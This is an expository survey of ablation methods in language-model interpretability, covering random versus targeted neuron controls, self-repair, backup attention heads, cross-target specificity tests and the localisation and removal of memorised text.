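Whether random ablation has a small or large effect depends on the test. In the base version of Gemma-3-1B, it raised perplexity on one body of text from 313 to 3,069 and lowered it on another from 347 to 123, while no benchmark score moved by more than 1.4 points. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero but raised perplexity on C4 only from 15.7 to 19.5. Random ablation raised it to 17.2, over a third of that increase. A control on one outcome therefore can't stand in for a control on another.

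### How likely a random draw is to hit a critical neuron

Suppose K of a model's N neurons are critical and a researcher draws n at random. The chance that the draw includes at least one critical neuron is approximately

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

With N = 1,245,184 and both K and n equal to 90, the chance that a random set contains at least one keystone neuron is 0.65%, or about 1 in 154. Even with 99 such sets, there is a 53% chance that none contains one. The chance that a given set contains two or more is about 1 in 47,000. If a collapse requires the loss of several keystone neurons at once, no practical number of random sets of this size will produce it.

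Causing a collapse probably does require removing several keystone neurons at once. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct has 11,483 keystone neurons, or 0.12% of its total, so a random set of the same size should include about 14 of them, unless the draw excluded them. Yet random ablation lowered the model's MMLU score only from 86.5% to 84.2%. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* similarly reports that masking a smaller subset of the critical neurons does not cause a collapse. It describes sharp transitions rather than a gradual decline, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude in a 72-billion-parameter model.

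Random draws can put an upper bound on K, the number of neurons that are critical on their own. If M random sets of n neurons all do little harm when removed, the 95% upper limit on K is about 3N/(nM), assuming that removing any one critical neuron would have had a visible effect. For 99 sets of 90 neurons, the limit is about 420, and a localised mechanism could involve far fewer neurons than that.

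Random removal can have little effect even when one or two neurons matter a great deal, especially on narrow tasks. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave a single MLP neuron the activation it would have had on the opposite kind of statement, and the model's total preference for the correct verdict fell by 52.7%. In the other three models, changing a pair of neurons lowered it by 54% to 57%. Zero or mean ablation would probably have a smaller effect than this counterfactual ablation. Still, a random draw of 0.1% of the neurons would include the Llama neuron only 0.1% of the time.

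Larger random sets of neurons are more likely to include a critical neuron, but removing them also does more general damage. In the keystone study, researchers zeroed increasingly large random sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The third column applies the formula above to the 90 keystone neurons.

| Random neurons zeroed | Nominal share | Chance of including a keystone neuron | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | Perplexity (C4) |
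|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 11.8 |
| 64 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 73.9% | 51.0% | 78.4% | 11.7 |
| 1,408 | 0.1% | 8% | 70.5% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 12.0 |
| 4,288 | 0.3% | 24% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 66.6% | 12.3 |
| 8,576 | 0.6% | 42% | 57.9% | 22.0% | 48.0% | 14.9 |
| 14,272 | 1% | 59% | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 3% | 94% | 21.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 142 |
| 71,936 | 5% | 99% | 18.6% | 0% | 2.0% | 447 |
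| 144,064 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

The counts imply a total of 1,441,792 neurons, not 1,245,184. The counts match exactly if the researchers took the same fraction of every matrix in every layer, rounded down, and counted the attention key and value matrices by their longer side. This difference hardly changes the chance of a hit. But at 0.01%, rounding down would leave no attention neurons, so all 64 neurons in that row would come from feed-forward matrices.

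Scores fall a long way when 1% of neurons are removed at random. The loss of thousands of ordinary neurons explains this better than the loss of a keystone neuron, though a 1% draw has about a 60% chance of including one. MATH500 and MGSM scores had already dropped by 9 and 13 points at 0.3%, where a draw is unlikely to include a keystone neuron, and the decline from there is fairly smooth. If single keystone neurons caused the damage, some draws would be disastrous and others harmless. Drawing many 1% sets, with the keystone neurons excluded from half of them, would settle the question.

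The sweep also gives a more informative comparison than the original control because it compares the numbers of neurons needed for equal damage, which avoids interpreting a random effect too small to measure. Reducing scores on all four benchmarks to zero took 90 selected neurons or about 144,000 random ones, 1,600 times as many.

### When the rest of the model makes up the loss

A component can also contribute a lot to an answer and still do little damage when removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each layer, they measured two things:

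- the *direct effect*, or what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer;
- the *total effect*, or how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they took from the ablated one. But when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit might then lower that logit by only 0.3.

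This is called *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in single attention heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They define its size as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

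Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablation usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If this is the only response, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

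Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, although no other component has taken over its function. The replacement rule also affects how often the divisor falls. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell on every token under zero ablation and on 91% of them under resampling.

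### Spare copies or released opposition

Self-repair could mean that the model holds a second copy of the information, which would count as distributed knowledge. It could also mean that other components were already offsetting the ablated component's effect and have less to offset once it is gone, which would not count as distributed knowledge.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that models contain backup copies of some functions. They studied GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads. The intact model's logit for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9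 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

A perfectly dormant backup is invisible in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score computed from these alone can tell them apart. Their method is to ablate each candidate twice:

1. measure the damage from ablating the candidate alone;
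2. ablate the main heads, then measure the additional damage from ablating the candidate as well;
3. rank the candidates by how much the damage grows.

This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads on depth, damage and change in output. Removing these sets instead lowered the rate to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

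Ahmad and colleagues argue for released opposition. Instead of only removing a signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the model is intact, at λ = 0 the critical neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and at λ = −1 their signal is reversed. If a later component acts as an emergency backup, its contribution should stay flat and then jump when the signal is lost. In most cases it followed a straight line:

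contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the signal. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal even in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to neurons in general.

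Suppose a neuron adds 5 to an answer's score and another component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3, which understates the neuron's importance. This happens even though no other component takes over the neuron's role and the model has no second copy of it.

The two accounts partly concern the same heads, because Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their straight line to GPT-2-small on the task with two names. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. Both kinds of response may occur together. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured a repair of 0.97 logits after ablating ten heads. Increased contributions from other components accounted for 0.51 logits, and the rest came from weaker suppression and rescaling.

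Larger models may have more redundancy across layers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* found that zeroing weights in one layer produced language errors in models with about 1 billion parameters but no detectable errors in one with 7 billion. The larger model did make errors when several layers were damaged at once. With a quarter of the weights zeroed in one kind of feed-forward matrix, 41% of responses fell into repetitive loops. A single-layer test would have missed this vulnerability. However, the result doesn't show whether other layers duplicate the damaged layer's function or compensate for its loss.

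Most of this evidence comes from removing components known to matter, not random MLP neurons, so it doesn't establish how much self-repair contributes to a small effect from random removal. Self-repair may matter more for targeted ablation, where it can make the effect of removing a very important set of neurons no larger than that of the random control.

### How much of the effect lies in the targeted set

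A large gap between targeted and random ablation need not mean that most of the knowledge lies in the targeted set, although it is often interpreted that way. An idealised calculation shows why. Suppose each neuron i has a non-negative effect eᵢ on the outcome, and the effects of different neurons add. Let E be the total effect of all N neurons.

A random set of n neurons includes each neuron with probability n/N, so its average effect is R = (n/N) × E. The total is therefore E = R × N/n. If the targeted set, also of n neurons, has an effect T, its share of the total is

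T/E = (T/R) × (n/N)

Suppose targeted ablation of 0.1% of neurons does 100 times as much damage as random ablation of the same number. The targeted neurons then account for 100 × 0.001 = 10% of the effect, and the other 90% lies elsewhere. For the same ratio, this share grows in proportion to the fraction of neurons ablated.

| Budget | Share if the ratio is 10 | Share if the ratio is 100 | Ratio if the targeted set has everything |
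|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| 5% | 50% | Impossible | 20 |

This is useful as a warning, but real models break its assumptions. For example, scores have a floor. Removing the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its MMLU score by 71.3 points, about 100 times the 0.7-point drop from removing the random set. The formula therefore implies a total effect of nearly 9,700 points, with the keystone neurons accounting for only 0.7% of it, but the score could fall by at most 71.3 points.

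Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has more room to grow, and it can be used to check whether effects add. If they do, the implied total R × N/n should be the same however many neurons are removed. In the random sweep, the rise in loss on web text implies a total of 17 nats when 0.1% of neurons are removed and 15 at 0.3%, but 48 at 1% and 83 at 3%. The effects were therefore roughly additive only up to about 0.3%.

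If the total is 16 nats, the 3.8-nat rise in loss from removing the keystone neurons would be about 24% of it. Using the single random set of 90 neurons instead implies a total of 59 nats and a share of about 6%. But removing that random set raised the loss by only 0.004 nats, which is far too small to divide by safely.

The formula can give badly wrong shares when neurons duplicate each other. A model of 1,000 neurons might have two that store the same fact, either of which is enough to recall it. If the targeted set contains just one of them, its effect and share are both zero, even though it stores the fact. If it consists of both, ablation removes all 100 points. A random pair has a 1 in 499,500 chance of being those two neurons, so the average random effect is about 0.0002 points and the formula gives a share of 99,900%.

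Neurons with negative effects also distort the targeted set's apparent share. Suppose some neurons add 100 units of support for the correct answer and others subtract 80, leaving a net effect of 20. A targeted set that adds 10 then appears to account for half of the effect, but it supplies only a tenth of the 100 units of support.

The share is therefore best treated as a rough figure for small budgets, where the implied total is stable. It should not appear in a paper's abstract as the percentage of knowledge found.

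### When random removal does as much harm

If random ablation does as much damage as targeted ablation, the knowledge may be distributed, or the ablation may be too destructive to show where the knowledge is. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reports results with a clear gap between the two kinds of ablation and results with no gap, all on the same task. The researchers trained small 12-layer models on English and one of 15 other languages, then looked for units that respond more strongly to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They zeroed the top 5% and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence.

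Targeted ablation of neurons inside the attention and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by about 3%, while random ablation of these neurons lowered it by less than 1%. Targeted ablation of hidden-state dimensions at the end of each layer also lowered accuracy, but ablating random dimensions lowered it by practically the same amount.

The choice of unit probably explains the result for hidden-state dimensions, because zeroing them can cause enough general damage to hide any effect specific to grammar. A researcher who tested only these dimensions might have concluded instead that these models have no specialised units for grammar.

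The result changed when each English sentence came after its translation into the model's other language. Targeted ablation of hidden-state dimensions then lowered accuracy by nearly 5%, more than ablating the finer units did. The researchers attribute this to weaker self-repair, because the translation moved most of the grammar units from the middle layers to the last few, which would leave few later layers to compensate. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure compensation directly. One test would be to repeat the ablation without translations while holding the later layers at their outputs from the intact model. If the explanation is right, the targeted effect should then grow.

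Random removal can even do more harm than targeted removal. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole layers, rather than neurons, from Qwen3.5-0.8B. This hybrid model has 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 of linear attention, which uses less compute to move information between tokens. For each type of attention, they compared skipping all its layers with skipping the same number of random layers.

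| Layers skipped | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 7.6 |
| All 6 ordinary attention layers | 21.0% | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6% | 41,154 |
| All 18 linear attention layers | 20.2% | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9% | 1,748,920 |

Accuracy is almost the same after targeted and random removal, but it had little room to differ. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the damaged models scored close to chance on several of them. Comparing scores near chance can't show whether the type of layer matters.

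Mean perplexity was 66 times as high after random removal of 6 layers as after targeted removal of the attention layers, but almost all of that gap comes from one of the five random draws. That draw included layer 0, the first in the model, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is lower than the 625 from targeted removal. This is the long-tail problem again, since the mean for random removal is far from every draw. Averaging loss instead of perplexity would reduce the influence of the extreme draw and give at most 7.1 nats for random removal, against 6.4 for targeted removal.

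The extreme draw also shows a mismatch between the random control and the targeted ablation. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so skipping the ordinary attention layers never removes it, whereas a random draw of 6 layers out of 24 includes it a quarter of the time. Borobia and colleagues advise caution about the 6-layer result for this reason. A fairer control would draw layers from similar depths and leave layer 0 in place.

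The comparison for 18 layers doesn't depend on one draw in the same way, but the models were too badly damaged for it to mean much. A model that gave equal probability to 250,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 250,000, and both versions had a higher perplexity than that. Removing fewer layers of each type, so that the model could still predict ordinary text after random removal, would give a result worth interpreting.

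## Testing whether the targeted neurons are specific

Ablating a targeted set can have a larger effect than ablating any of the random sets, even if the targeted neurons aren't specific to the target. Ablating neurons that the whole model depends on, such as the keystone neurons, also has a larger effect than ablating random ones. Matching the random sets more closely to the targeted set makes researchers less likely to mistake such neurons for specific ones, but can't rule out the mistake.

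A *cross-target control* tests specificity more directly. The researcher uses the same method to select neurons for a different target, ablates them with the same budget and replacement rule, and measures performance on the original target again. If ablating neurons selected for arithmetic harms performance on questions about capitals as much as ablating neurons selected for capitals, the method has found neurons that matter, but not ones specific to capitals.

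### Filling in the whole table

A researcher with several targets can ablate the neurons identified for each target in turn, testing the model on all the targets each time. The invented figures below are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Set ablated (all figures invented) | Capitals | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals neurons | 45 | 28 | 2 |
| Arithmetic neurons | 4 | 40 | 3 |
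| Grammar neurons | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| Random neurons | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Removing each targeted set lowers the score on its own task by at least 19 points more than removing random neurons does, so all three sets would pass a random control. But in the grammar row, removing the grammar neurons harms the other two tasks more than it harms grammar. In the arithmetic column, the score falls by 28 to 40 points whichever targeted set is removed, so arithmetic is fragile and the 40-point drop is weak evidence that the arithmetic neurons are special.

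*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* summarises each column with a *specificity gap*:

specificity gap = drop from the target's own set − average drop from the other targets' sets

Here the gap is 28 points for capitals, 8.5 for arithmetic and 17.5 for grammar. The grammar gap is fairly large even though ablating the grammar neurons mostly harms other tasks, because the grammar column leaves out that harm. The same calculation along the grammar row gives 20 − 32.5 = −12.5 points. A study should report both gaps.

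A permutation test can check the table as a whole. The researcher adds up the drops on the diagonal (45 + 40 + 20 = 105), then does the same for every other way of pairing the sets with the tasks. The other five pairings give 83, 72, 61, 52 and 41, so the diagonal sum is the largest of the six and p = 1/6. Each pairing uses every set once and every task once, so a generally harmful set or a fragile task raises all the sums equally, provided the effects add. The lowest possible p-value is 1/6 with three targets, 1/24 (0.042) with four and 1/120 with five.

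If no suitable second target exists, the researcher can match the general damage instead. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating what it calls a model's core raised perplexity enormously and made the model worse at predicting human brain activity. A random control couldn't fully rule out general damage as the reason for the worse predictions, so the paper suggests comparing ablations that harm language modelling equally. For example, if ablating 200 capital-city neurons raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.3 nats, and it takes 9,000 random neurons to do the same, the researcher would compare accuracy on capitals after those two ablations.

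### Double dissociation

The table of targets and ablated sets extends the *double dissociation*, an old method from neuropsychology. In a double dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another region impairs B and spares A. Both halves of the pattern are needed. If a patient can no longer calculate but can still read, calculation may be more fragile, so that almost any injury would affect it first. A second patient who can calculate but not read makes that explanation much less plausible.

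In the invented table, capitals and grammar show only half of the pattern. Removing the capitals neurons lowers the capitals score by 45 points and the grammar score by 2, but removing the grammar neurons lowers the capitals score by 30 points and the grammar score by 20.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* notes that Plaut and Shallice produced this pattern in 1993 with graded damage to a small network without separate modules. The pattern shows only that two sets of neurons contribute differently to two tasks.

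Two functions may be separable even if ablating neurons fails to separate them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that have no computation in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored each ablation on an index of double dissociation. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing neurons scored 0.00. Removing directions in activation space scored 0.37 when they found the directions by learning a rotation, and 0.47 when they used a more flexible linear transformation.

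A method that learns directions has more freedom than one that picks neurons from a list, although Saha and colleagues measured the ablations on held-out data. The two tasks could be largely separate because each relied on a different combination of the same neurons. Therefore, even when neuron ablation gives a null result, the functions may still separate in some other unit.

### Whole domains: language and three kinds of reasoning

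*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* applies cross-target controls to broad abilities. It uses 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". The researchers scored every MLP neuron by

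score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activation. They then:

1. selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is about 1,770 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct;
2. ablated them while the model performed a different task;
3. compared the drops on tasks from the same domain with the drops on tasks from other domains.

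No set of neurons was tested on the task used to select it, so the "same domain" column below shows damage to other tasks in the domain. All figures are drops in percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Domain | Replacement value | Domain's sets, tested on the same domain | Domain's sets, tested on other domains | Other domains' sets, tested on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
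| | Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Formal | Counterfactual | 32.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| | Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Physical | Counterfactual | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| | Mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| | Zero | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Social | Counterfactual | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| | Mean | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| | Zero | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The same-domain drop is the largest in every row, and language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is less convincing. Under counterfactual ablation, ablating its own neuron sets lowered its score by 5.6 points and ablating other domains' sets lowered it by 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

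The study has no random-neuron control, but the last column serves much the same purpose. Removing equally large sets of neurons selected for other domains lowered language accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the number of neurons removed can't explain a drop of 6 to 20 points.

The replacement rule hardly affects the direction of the result but greatly changes its size. For language, the ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage falls from 49 under counterfactual ablation to about 10 under mean ablation and 12 under zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation gives the model misleading information, so its large drops show that the neurons can influence the output, but not that the task depends on them. Under zero and mean ablation, physical and social reasoning lose less than 4 points. Either those tasks barely depend on these neurons, or other neurons make up for their loss.

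The share of neurons ablated also matters. When the researchers raised it from 0.05% to 5%, the same-domain drop, averaged over the four domains, rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points, and the drop in other domains rose from 1.2 to 16.6. The ratio of the two drops fell from 12.9 to 2.6, but the difference between them grew from 13.8 to 26.4 points, so a paper could report that specificity fell or rose depending on which measure it used.

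Tasks in one domain often share wording and layout, which might explain some of the carry-over. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples. The researchers therefore measured how much the neuron sets for different tasks overlapped, and found that the overlap followed the four domains even after they allowed for the similarity of the prompts. They also repeated the selection in GPT-2-small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, and found little grouping outside language. Groups produced by shared wording should have appeared in this model too. These are good checks, but they concern which neurons the method selects, and the researchers didn't repeat them for the ablation results.

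The researchers also asked Qwen to explain in free text how heat ages a rubber band. When they zeroed language neurons, the physics was correct but the grammar was broken. When they zeroed physical-reasoning neurons instead, the grammar was good but the physics was wrong. This is a vivid double dissociation, but it comes from a single question and used the 5% budget, at which ablation also does considerable damage outside the targeted domain.

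### Single tasks: circuits that beat random ones but are not specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes both a random control and a cross-target control. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and a task that asks which of two people receives something. For each task, the researchers:

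1. scored every unit on 1,000 examples by the estimated effect of swapping its activation with its value on an altered prompt;
2. kept the top 10% of units for each example;
3. took as the task's circuit all units that made the cut in at least half of the examples;
4. zeroed the circuit and tested 200 new examples of every task.

One version of the experiment used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and the other used single MLP neurons. The random controls had the same number of units of each type as the circuit, drawn from outside it. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the scores from gradients.

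| Units and scoring method | Extra loss compared with random units (% of intact accuracy) | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The top row gives the strongest reason not to rely on random controls. These circuits did far more damage than random units, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit). In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks.

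The random control for these circuits also can't match their number of MLP blocks. The addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, which leaves too few for a control drawn from the remaining components. Some of the 56% may therefore come from comparing MLP blocks with attention heads. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it compares one selected circuit with another.

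Neuron circuits were much more specific, but not exclusive to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour task and the two science sets. Ablating neurons selected for other tasks still removed 26% to 31%. The average specificity gap also shrank as circuits grew. For EAP-IG, it fell from 29.4 points to 18.1 when the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%.

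The neuron circuits also represent individual examples poorly. At the median, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit. In the task about two people, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the 256 sparse-autoencoder latents shared by at least half of the examples also left accuracy unchanged. But zeroing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A null result from ablating a task-wide set therefore does not rule out strong dependence within each example.

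The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect on which circuit was found. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A cross-target control that used a different selection method would therefore reflect differences between the methods as much as differences between the targets.

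### One passage: the INJ and DEL benchmarks

Chang and colleagues asked the same question about single passages of text in two benchmarks, INJ and DEL. INJ is their test with new sentences planted in known value vectors, and each sentence has its own copy of the model. A selection method names a share of the neurons in each layer, and the score is its recall:

recall = tuned neurons that the method named / all tuned neurons

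The baseline is random selection, where naming 0.5% of neurons finds 0.5% of the tuned ones on average. In Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% of value vectors tuned and 0.5% of neurons named, the best method, Hard Concrete, found 82.3% of the tuned neurons. It learns a nearly on-or-off switch for each neuron and is trained to keep the passage intact with as few neurons as possible. Ranking neurons by activation size times value vector length found 59.5%. Integrated gradients, the method behind the original work on knowledge neurons, found 39.6%.

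All these methods therefore locate real traces of the sentence. But INJ can't show whether the neurons they identify are specific, since each copy of the model has only one planted sentence. Chang and colleagues also note that some of the tuned weights may not contribute to the memory.

DEL uses passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 for each Pythia model and set five aside for tuning the methods. Each passage has a 32-token opening, used as the prompt, and a 48-token continuation. The researchers zeroed the neurons selected for one passage and measured how many tokens of its continuation the model still predicted correctly. With the same neurons zeroed, they also measured accuracy on the other memorised passages and perplexity on 2,048 random texts. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of neurons removed from every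 layer except the lowest.

| Selection method | Drop on the target passage (points) | Drop on other memorised passages (points) | Change in perplexity on random texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming (a similar method with softer switches) | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

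The Hard Concrete neurons look far more specific when judged against the random control than against other memorised passages. Ablating them damaged the target passage hundreds of times as much as ablating random neurons did, but only about four times as much as it damaged the other memorised passages. Those passages also suffered far more damage than they did under random ablation, so many of the neurons seem to serve memorised text more widely. Perplexity on random texts changed little, which suggests that the model doesn't need most of these neurons for text in general.

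Integrated gradients erased less of the target than the most effective method but was more specific, with a ratio of 6.6 to 1 between the drop in the target and the drop in other passages. Specificity also depended on how many neurons were removed. With only 0.1% removed, Hard Concrete lowered the target by 29.2 points and other passages by 3.8, a ratio of 7.7 to 1.

An average over all other passages doesn't show which ones were damaged. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of these works together, so the model may have learned them together. They leave open whether their methods failed to separate the passages or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. Only the second explanation would limit how much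 a better selection method could help.

### Later tests of memorised text

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) applied the five selection methods to Pythia models, reusing Chang and colleagues' memorised passages. Methods that removed individual weights reduced memorisation more than methods that removed whole neurons. A plausible reason is that a single neuron's weights can be involved in producing several texts, so removing the whole neuron affects more than the targeted text.

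BalancedSubnet builds specificity into the selection of weights. It extends Subnet, a method that searches for weights that memorised sequences need, by adding a penalty for choosing weights that other sequences also need. The comparison between them used small models trained on number sequences, some of which contained a trigger followed by a fixed number repeated to the end. Before any weights were removed, the model reproduced 99.5% of these planted sequences and had a test accuracy of 97.0%. Subnet reduced reproduction to 1.1% and accuracy to 61.6%, while BalancedSubnet reduced reproduction to 0% and accuracy only to 96.8%.

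In this case, the damage to other sequences was therefore largely due to the selection method. But a method that penalises such damage needs a stricter cross-target control, because it has already been optimised to avoid harming certain texts. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured accuracy on test data, and a study of specificity should likewise use comparison targets that were not used to select the neurons.

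Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that some texts are harder to isolate than others. They trained models on short children's stories, including 100 items repeated 128 times each. These items were ordinary stories in one version and stories joined to random strings of tokens in the other. They then used pruning and integrated gradients to locate the neurons responsible for the repeated items, and removed those neurons. With both methods, the removal did more damage to the model's general performance when the repeated items were ordinary stories. Integrated gradients was highly effective at erasing the random strings but less effective at erasing the ordinary stories.

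Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model in which the location was known in advance, because repeated stories could change only certain neurons and all other stories could change only the rest. Removing the first group still worsened predictions on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. The remaining neurons had apparently adapted to the presence of those assigned to repeated stories. The first group would therefore have appeared unspecific in a cross-target test, even though only the repeated stories had trained it.

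### Does the breadth of the target explain the disagreement?

Specificity varies about as much within each level of target (domain, task or passage) as between levels. Whole domains look fairly specific in these studies and single passages less so, but the variation makes this weak evidence that broad targets are easier to isolate than narrow ones. Zero-ablating the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did about 12 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, compared with only 2.5 times for the social reasoning neurons. For single passages, the Hard Concrete ratio was about 4 in Pythia-6.9B and 12 in GPT2-XL. For the four tasks in Gemma 2 2B with a clear effect, the ratio was between roughly 2 and 4.

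Breadth also can't explain the largest contrast within a single study. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG specificity gap was 0.7 points for heads and blocks but 29.4 for neurons, on the same tasks and models. The studies also targeted different shares of neurons. The domain study removed 0.1% of neurons, while the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained nearly 1%.

The choice of comparison targets may be a better explanation. In the domain study, ablating neurons selected for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, averaged over six models. These neurons are therefore quite specific to a domain but not to a task. The single passages show much the same pattern, since ablating one address's neurons also damages other addresses. In the circuit study, the five comparison tasks for ARC Easy include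 ARC Challenge, which lowers the specificity gap because the two tasks' neuron circuits overlap far more than those of any other pair.

A target's content may also affect how easily it can be isolated. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that a memorised paragraph, unlike a single fact, depends on many triggers spread through the text and on the model's general language ability. This would make a passage hard to isolate even though it is a very narrow target. Ghosal and colleagues' random strings were just as narrow as their ordinary stories but easier to remove, which suggests that a text is harder to remove when it has more in common with everything else the model has learned.

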